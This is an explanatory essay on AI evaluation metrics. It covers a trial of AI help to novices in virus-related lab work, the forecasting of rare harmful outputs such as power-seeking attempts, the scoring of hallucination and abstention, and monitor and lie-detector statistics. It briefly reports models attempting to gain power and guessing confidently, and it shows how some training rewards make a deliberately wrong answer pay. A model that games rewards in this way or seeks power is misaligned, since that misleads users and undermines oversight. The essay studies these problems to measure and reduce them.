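AI models do well on written tests of biology, but making a virus also takes skilled work with living cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to see whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in laboratory research.

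All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Nobody gave them instructions for the experiments. They could try each task as often as they liked, so the trial measured whether they succeeded at least once, which is the right metric for a misuser who keeps trying.

| | With AI | Internet only | P value |
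|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The first row is the preregistered primary endpoint. It shows no sign that AI helped, but the estimate is imprecise because only nine people finished. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This is strong evidence against a fivefold increase, but a trial of this size would miss a true doubling more than half the time.

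The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance, and people with AI managed it about six days sooner. The difference is significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others weakens randomization's protection against bias. AI was less useful for molecular cloning, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents.

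Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the same result on a registered endpoint.

The benefit of AI was most consistent for partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

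The primary endpoint works like exact match, and the count of steps works like per-token accuracy. Someone who wants a finished virus gains nothing from completing most of the steps, so the primary endpoint better measures how much mid-2025 AI added to the risk from a lone novice with eight weeks in a laboratory. The AI apparently didn't add much, and five people finished without it.

The steps are more informative about how the risk could change. If AI already helps people complete the early steps, a newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could raise the completion rate quickly. Several people working together might also combine their partial successes, which this trial did not test. The models are now more than a year old, so the result can't rule out a dangerous capability in current ones. A new trial with the same endpoints would show whether the extra progress now leads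 to completed work.

### Rare behavior at scale

A developer might test 1,000 prompts before release, and the model might then receive billions, so a behavior that never appears in the test can still appear many times in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behavior.

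Counting harmful answers gives a zero for nearly every prompt. The elicitation probability can distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if neither produces one in the test. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every token, so evaluators can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular text.

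An average can hide the few prompts with a high elicitation probability. Suppose the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above x is 0.00000001/x. Then one prompt in a thousand has a probability above 1 in 100,000, and one in ten million has a probability above 1 in 10.

| Number of prompts | Typical highest probability | Typical average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 8 in 100 million |
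| 10 million | 1 in 10 | about 17 in 100 million |

The average only doubles, while the highest probability becomes 10,000 times as large. An evaluator who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see nothing harmful. Among the answers to ten million prompts, they could expect one or two harmful ones.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, so a developer can measure the growth in a small test and extend the trend. They predicted when several undesirable behaviors would appear, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempting to gain power. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test.

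The average, if the developer can estimate it, is the right metric for the expected number of harmful answers in ordinary use. The highest probability matters more for misuse, because someone who finds a prompt that works can use it again. If a prompt has a one-in-ten chance of producing a harmful answer each time, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one.

A forecast of this kind assumes that the prompts people use resemble those in the test. People who search for a prompt that works could find one much sooner than forecast, and then share it.

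## How should a system that may decline to answer be scored?

Most of the metrics so far assume that a system answers every question. But a chatbot can say that it doesn't know, and a judge can pass a doubtful case to someone else. Researchers call this selective prediction, and a system's coverage is the share of cases it answers.

Suppose two chatbots take a test of 100 questions. P answers all of them, while Q answers only 50.

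| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy over answered questions | 60% | 90% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs L | 60 − 40L | 45 − 5L |

Accuracy over all questions gives Q no credit for making 35 fewer mistakes. Accuracy over answered questions can reward declining too much, since a chatbot could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the other 99. The last row gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and minus L for a wrong answer. Q then scores higher if 45 − 5L is more than 60 − 40L, meaning L is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

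The same scoring implies a rule for each question. If the chatbot has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and declining is worth zero. It should therefore answer only when

p > L/(1 + L).

This confidence threshold is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3, and 90% when L is 9. P and Q tie when L is 3/7, which puts the threshold at 30%. If they differ only in when they decline, the tie occurs there because 15 of P's 50 extra answers, or 30%, are right.

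The penalty is another way of stating the cost ratio from the comparison of judges. Dividing every score by 1 + L gives a right answer a score of 1 − t and a wrong one a score of −t, where t is the threshold L/(1 + L).

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set L to zero, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can raise its expected score by naming a date, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive to guess is one reason chatbots state falsehoods with confidence.

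Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out.

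| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions at L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. But for every 100 questions, it gives 51 more answers, of which it gets only two more right and 49 more wrong. The ranking flips once L exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04, so someone who prefers o4-mini must think that one right answer makes up for more than 24 wrong ones. (They are different models, so guessing may not explain the whole difference.)

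According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally get as many answers right as possible while minimizing wrong ones. These aims conflict, so ranking the two models requires deciding how many wrong answers a right one is worth. At L = 1, a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold rule solved for L, so a target of 50% means a penalty of 1 and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

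One argument for stating the target in the instructions is that a hidden penalty for wrong answers favors whichever model happens to have the right amount of caution. Model P does better under a low penalty and model Q under a high one. A model that is given the target can adjust how often it declines, so one model could be best at every target. Evaluators could check whether it adjusts by repeating the test with different targets. At a target of 90%, for example, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right.

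Several Indian entrance exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence targets to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, so that developers can't ignore the targets.

### Can a model tell when to decline?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring cannot solve the problem, because a language model has no way to detect that its answer lacks a basis in fact. If a benchmark rewards "I don't know", the model will learn to produce those words in contexts that resemble its training examples, whether or not they are appropriate.

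This is not entirely true, because a model's stated confidence can be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model whose confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 would mean no information. That is far from perfect, so the model will still make some confident mistakes, but it is enough to make declining useful. OpenAI adds that recognizing one's limits can be easier than finding the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori.

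*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument about incentives but narrows it. On a multiple-choice test, guessing raises a model's score even when the model has no information about the answer. On open questions, a blind guess is almost never right, so the gain depends on the model having some information about the answer. A benchmark affects training directly only if developers train on it, but they can also use its scores to decide which version of a model to release, which would favor the versions that guess.

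Another worry is that models will decline too much. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and a model that does this may not be much use. But declining more often helped Llama-3.1-8B. It and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, so Llama is better for any L above zero.

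The scoring can take this into account by charging a cost D for declining. Answering is then better when p − (1 − p)L is more than −D, which lowers the threshold to

p > (L − D)/(1 + L).

With L = 1 and D = 0.5, the model should answer when it is more than 25% confident instead of 50%. D should be small if the user can easily look up the answer and larger if the model is their only source.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no single penalty can match the harm of a mistake for every user, and they would accept a somewhat arbitrary target as long as the instructions state it. Their three categories also leave out responses that hedge or ask a question, and they don't distinguish a long biography with one false date from one with twenty.

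### A leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that sets L to 1. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. This is vaguer than a confidence target because it doesn't tell them the penalty. The score is

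100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, at only 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it follows from the penalty they chose, under which a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

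The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. At the start of November 2026, the model with the highest accuracy was again not the one with the highest net score. The table compares the two, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and values derived from them.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
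| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, and Carbon had the highest net score. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable would have the higher net score of the two if L, the penalty for a wrong answer, were below roughly 0.5.

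Artificial Analysis's scores show similar reversals earlier in the year. In March, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on accuracy, 56% to 55%, but trailed it on the net score, 16 to 33. In April, GPT-5.5 came first on accuracy but third on the net score. In the September reversal, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by only one point on the net score, 44 to 43, although Fable had the highest accuracy. In August, however, Artificial Analysis listed the same three leaders in the same order on both metrics.

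The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. On its own, this rate is a poor way to choose a model, because a model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however little it knows. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

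The rate can also be higher for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 didn't get 32 right, and it gave a wrong answer to 22 of those, so its rate is about 69%. A model with 20 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 40 refusals would have a rate of 50%, despite making nearly twice as many mistakes.

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines these metrics differently in its overall Intelligence Index, giving a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination (one minus the hallucination rate). A model that declined every question would earn five of the 15 available points. GPT-5, which had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% at launch, would earn slightly less than five.

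### The area under the risk-coverage curve

If a system gives a confidence for each answer, evaluators can test every confidence threshold instead of choosing one penalty. They accept answers one at a time, from most to least confident. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the standard definitions. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers, usually the share that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

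*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. An invented example with 20 answers from each of two systems shows the problem.

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers, most confident first | 1, 19, 20 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
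| AUROC for telling right answers from wrong | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0.080 |

V makes fewer mistakes and ranks its answers better by AUROC, but its AURC is much worse. Its most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 33% after three. This mistake contributes 0.180 of V's AURC of 0.188. Moving it from first place to second would lower the AURC by 0.05, while moving a mistake from 19th to 20th would lower it by less than 0.003.

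Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted mistakes by the total number of cases, including the ones the system declines. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. Moving a mistake down one place now has the same effect anywhere in the ranking. With a for accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Raising accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always improves the AUGRC, but it doesn't always improve the area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve (AURC).

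The AUGRC isn't better for every user. A user who accepts only the most confident half of the answers gets one mistake in ten from V and none from W, and so should choose W. Traub and colleagues agree that selective risk at a chosen threshold suits a particular application, and intend the AUGRC for general comparisons of methods. They also suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

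In a test of 13 ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking correct answers above mistakes. The other method made 446 mistakes, but four confident ones accounted for the main peaks in its selective risk. The images that led to such mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC may partly measure errors in the test set.

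### How a better model can have a worse AUROC

Some researchers evaluate a model's confidence by AUROC alone, with right answers as the positive cases. AUROC doesn't depend on how many wrong answers there are, so a model can give fewer wrong answers and still get a worse score.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, all with high confidence. It gives 30 of its wrong answers low confidence and the other ten high confidence. Its AUROC is (30 + 10/2)/40 = 0.875, because ties count as half. The developer then fixes the 30 low-confidence mistakes, so the model answers those questions correctly with high confidence. Only the ten high-confidence mistakes remain, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

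The new model gives 90 right answers without increasing the number of confident mistakes, so the AUGRC improves from 0.11 to 0.05. The old model had the better AUROC only because it made many mistakes that were easy to spot.

Damani and colleagues report a small real example. Before they trained it, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 39.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.54. After ordinary training for right answers, its accuracy was 63.0% and its AUROC was 0.50. By the formula above, its AUGRC improved from 0.292 to 0.185. Both AUROCs are close to chance, so the model had little ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones even before training. Still, choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the version that was wrong about 60% of the time.

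### Passing doubtful cases to another judge

In AI oversight, declining often means deferring to another judge. A cheap model might check every answer and send the doubtful ones to a more expensive model or a person. Researchers call this a cascade.

Suppose the second judge has a probability f of being right about a case, and asking it costs r. Deferring is worth f − (1 − f)L − r, so the first judge should give its own verdict when

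p > f − r/(1 + L).

If asking the second judge has no downside, the first judge should defer whenever the second is more likely than the first to be right about that particular case. The second judge's average accuracy on all cases isn't enough to decide this.

Suppose the first judge in a cascade keeps 60 of 100 cases, gets 51 of them right, and defers the other 40 to a second judge. The second judge would get 75 right if it judged all 100. If the cases that are difficult for one judge aren't especially difficult for the other, we can expect the second judge to get 30 of the 40 deferred cases right, for a total of 81. But if the same cases are difficult for both, 51 of the second judge's 75 correct answers might be on cases the first judge kept, leaving only 24 on the deferred ones. The cascade would then get 75 right, the same as the second judge alone.

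Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found something close to this second situation. They tested judges that apply a rubric, a list of criteria for grading texts such as essays and chatbot replies. The cheap judges were decision models, which give probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing text. (Artificial Analysis now ranks such models, partly on questions they may decline.) The main decision model, Jev, cost between 1/29 and 1/325 as much as the three language models tested.

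Seven of the nine sets of tasks asked for ratings on an ordered scale. On six of those seven, Jev's confidence had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and that of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had one between 0.60 and 0.78. This is a modest but useful signal, and it suggests that sending the doubtful cases to a language model should help. (On essays by language learners, neither model's confidence was much better than chance.)

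With the three language models as second judges, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. This figure is optimistic because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on the same cases they used to measure the gain. When they chose it on separate cases in their main runs, these cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

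Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with ordered scales and checked the language models' verdicts on the same cases. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If their errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. A cascade doesn't defer such confident errors to a language model, but deferring them would hardly have helped.

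Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. Where several people had rated each case, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev could still match the best language model for less than half its cost.

The AUROC of the first judge's confidence therefore can't show how much a cascade will help. A team choosing a second judge should test it on the cases the first judge defers. The team should also check a sample of the first judge's confident verdicts against reliable labels, because two judges that agree may both be wrong.

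### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This has the same effect as a test with L = 0, because a model that declines can't earn anything. Damani and colleagues therefore ask the model to state a confidence q with each answer, and they subtract a Brier score from the reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

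where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected Brier score is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. If it gave an answer with no chance of being right and stated a confidence of zero, it would get a perfect Brier score but a reward of zero.

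This reward is closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, where t is the confidence target. A model with confidence q then answers at every target below q. If all targets from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its average score is q − q²/2 when it is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which are the rewards in the formula. Training with the Brier term is therefore like training on every confidence target at once.

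Log loss is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work as a replacement for the Brier score. With log loss, an honest model's expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

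If a model is scored with log loss plus one point for a right answer, and its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, it scores higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and saying so. This is because the log-loss penalty for uncertainty outweighs the expected gain from the point. A larger reward for right answers reduces the problem but can't remove it. With ten points for a right answer, a deliberate mistake still scores higher when the best answer has less than about a 1-in-8,000 chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if right answers have enough weight.

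The Qwen model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Some of the paragraphs needed to answer them were removed so that the answer would often be uncertain.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would produce the results in the first row, since 37% of its answers were wrong. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error, with little or no loss of accuracy.

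Training a separate model to predict which answers were right did almost as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but it requires running two models. The Brier term carried over somewhat better to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the separate model and 0.46 for ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. The untrained model's error was 0.40, so ordinary training had made its confidence on unfamiliar questions less reliable. Even with the Brier term, the error is large enough that a user who set a threshold of 90% on these questions couldn't count on 90% of the accepted answers being right.

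## When is a reversal only noise?

An apparent reversal is worth acting on only if it would persist with a second sample of examples, more accurate labels and a different mix of questions. Some metrics are much more sensitive than others to each of these changes.

### How many cases does a metric rest on?

Suppose a team sets a lie detector's threshold, then tests the detector on 1,000 honest replies and 100 lies. It flags 10 of the honest replies and 70 of the lies.

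| Metric | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 95.4% to 97.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.845 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| TPR | 70% | 60% to 79% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Precision if one reply in 1,000 is a lie | 6.5% | 3.7% to 12.7% |

The last interval includes only the uncertainty in the FPR. Accuracy looks precise because it averages over all 1,100 replies. The FPR is estimated from ten false alarms, and a second sample could easily contain 6 or 15. For a company with 100,000 replies, 100 of them lies, the interval corresponds to about 480 to 1,830 false alarms.

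Even if the team sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among the same 1,000 honest replies, so that the detector flags exactly 1% of them, the share of all honest replies above that score still varies by chance. *FARE* (2026) gives the true FPR's distribution as Beta(r, m + 1 − r) when the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores. With r = 10 and m = 1,000, the middle 95% runs from 0.48% to 1.70%. For the two lie detectors compared earlier, this would put X's TPR between 10% and 25%, and Y's between 34% and 70%. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore large, but it couldn't by itself eliminate Y's lead.

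A test with no false alarms can also be weak evidence. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents flagged none of 75 harmless cases, which is still compatible with an FPR of 4.8%. The study had only 38 positive cases, two short of its preset minimum, so it did not use the results to choose a monitor. To show with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 1%, a team needs about 300 honest replies with no false alarms, rising to about 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

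### Comparing two systems on the same examples

Separate intervals usually exaggerate the uncertainty of a comparison, because an unusually hard sample makes both systems score worse. A paired bootstrap accounts for this. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test examples, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Both systems' outputs for each example stay together. The evaluator recalculates the metric for both systems, records the difference, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those differences is the 95% interval for the difference between the systems.

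For AUROC or TPR, it makes sense to draw the lies and the honest replies separately, so that the number of each stays fixed. If the threshold was set from a sample, the evaluator should redraw that sample too and reset the threshold each time.

Suppose detector A is right about 800 of 1,000 replies and detector B about 780. If they disagree on only 60 replies, with A right on 40 and B on 20, the interval for A's lead is about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. If they disagree on 300, with A right on 160 and B on 140, the interval is about −1.4 to 5.4 points, which includes zero, so the same lead could be noise. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) explains that the precision of a paired comparison depends on how many answers differ, not on the size of the test set.

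A reversal consists of two differences in opposite directions, and the interval for each difference should exclude zero. A lead of 0.001 in log loss, like XGBoost's on the breast cancer data, needs this check before anyone treats it as part of a reversal.

Bootstrap resamples can't include rare cases that the original sample missed. If none of 75 harmless cases triggers a false alarm, none will in any resample, and the bootstrap interval for the FPR will run from zero to zero. An exact binomial interval, such as the one that gave 4.8% above, is safer for very small counts.

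Resampling examples also doesn't test whether a ranking would hold with a different mix of tasks. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) therefore resampled whole tasks. One model came first in 52% of the resamples, but in only 27% after a single task, BoolQ, was removed. A ranking like this depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator included.

### Four hallucination detectors and very few right answers

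*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four ways of detecting made-up answers on two small language models. Each model answered 200 trivia questions. One detector used the model's token probabilities, one used the overlap in wording between repeated answers, and two used the agreement in meaning between repeated answers. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
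|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy goes from last to first, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models. But Llama got only 12 questions right and Qwen only 5, so the intervals are 0.13 to 0.36 wide.

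On Qwen, each right answer determines a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one right answer past 18% of the wrong ones would change a detector's AUROC by 0.036, which is the gap between the best and worst detectors. A correlation of −0.80 could also be chance, since two random orderings of four detectors have a correlation that low or lower one time in six.

Mittal and Mittal acknowledge that the small number of right answers limits what they can conclude. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the detectors are equally good, and a paired bootstrap on their released scores could be more informative. For now, the audit shows that a published ranking may not carry over to another model, but it doesn't show that this ranking really reversed.

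### One confident mistake can decide log loss

Suppose a judge answers ten yes-or-no questions with complete certainty and gets one wrong. Its log loss is infinite, so evaluators usually cap the probabilities, and the cap they choose then largely determines the score.

| Highest probability allowed | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.346 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 |
| 0.999999 | 1.38 |

With a cap of 0.99, the nine right answers add 9 × 0.010 = 0.09 to the total and the mistake adds −ln 0.01 = 4.61, so the mistake accounts for 98% of the score. One of the three judges compared earlier, which never gave a probability above 0.7, had a log loss of 0.469 under any of these caps. The certain judge scores better than that with a cap of 0.95, almost the same with 0.99, and much worse with 0.999.

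Published caps on forecasts differ widely. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) keeps forecasts between 0.05 and 0.95, while *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) allows them to come within 0.000001 of 0 or 1. Their log losses would not be comparable even on the same questions.

A cap can also reward dishonest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) considers a score that treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. If an event has a true probability of 0.0005, a forecaster does slightly better by calling it impossible, so the score is no longer proper. Limiting forecasts at both ends avoids this incentive, but every forecast beyond the limit gets the same score, so a cap of 0.999 is unsuitable for distinguishing a risk of one in 2,000 from one in a million.

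Evaluators should state the cap before they see the results, and preferably also report the score under a stricter and a looser cap. If two systems change order between caps, the comparison depends on a few confident mistakes, and reading those examples will be more useful than arguing about the average.

### When the mix of questions changes

The Brier score has no such extremes, but it is hard to compare across question sets. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 when that rate is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 5%.

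*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example with 50 questions at a base rate of 50% and 50 at a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions. Another knows nothing about the 5% questions but lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

| | Expert on rare events | Expert on even questions |
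|---|---|---|
| Brier score, rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score, even questions | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average with 50 of each | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Average with 90 rare and 10 even | 0.025 | 0.058 |

With equal numbers of rare events and even questions, the second forecaster wins despite being far from perfect on the even questions. The first removes all the error on rare events, but that error was only 0.0475. With 90 rare events and 10 even questions, the order flips, although neither forecaster has changed. The two tie when about 32% of the questions are even.

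Both forecasters also score much better in the last row. A team that compared one forecaster's 0.058 with the other's 0.125 from a different test would therefore pick the wrong one for those 90 rare events. Reporting the groups separately solves this. A team can also report the share of the baseline error that a forecaster removes, which is 100% for the first on rare events and 40% for the second on even questions.

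*trajectory-judge* (2026) notes that F1 and calibration error also depend on the share of positives. TPR and FPR don't depend on it, but they can still change if the new questions contain harder lies.

### Calibration error and the number of bins

To calculate expected calibration error, evaluators sort answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. The result depends on where the bin boundaries are set.

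Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.72 and gets 82% of them right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.78 and gets 68% right. With ten bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero. With 20 bins, the groups fall into different bins and the error is 0.10.

Calibration error is especially sensitive to the number of bins for language models because they often repeat a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most of the stated confidences were one of two or three values, and GPT-5.2's calibration error on a standard knowledge test differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

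The number of bins can reverse a comparison. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relation between calibration error and predictive quality flipped between 5 and 2,000 bins. With many bins, each holds few cases, so chance differences between predictions and outcomes count as miscalibration. Suppose 1,000 events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 bins, a forecaster who states every probability correctly will have a calibration error of about 0.10 by chance alone. A forecaster who always says 50% will have an error of only about 0.01, because every event falls in the same bin.

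Lu and colleagues show that squaring the gap in each bin, with suitable weights, removes the reward for vague forecasts. Large differences can survive any reasonable choice of bins, and a comparison that holds under several binning rules is unlikely to be an artifact of the bins. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a model's original confidences had an error between 0.133 and 0.156 under five binning rules, and both recalibrated versions had lower errors under all five.

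### Wrong labels

If some labels are wrong, even a perfect system gets a bad score. On a balanced test set with a share p of labels flipped at random, a true AUROC of A becomes

A(1 − 2p) + p,

as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Accuracy shrinks in the same way. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect system measures 0.90. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, point out that the best systems lose the most, while one at chance level loses nothing. The damage is worse when positives are rare. If a tenth of replies are lies, the same 10% error rate lowers a perfect detector's AUROC to 0.74, because half of the replies labelled as lies are then honest.

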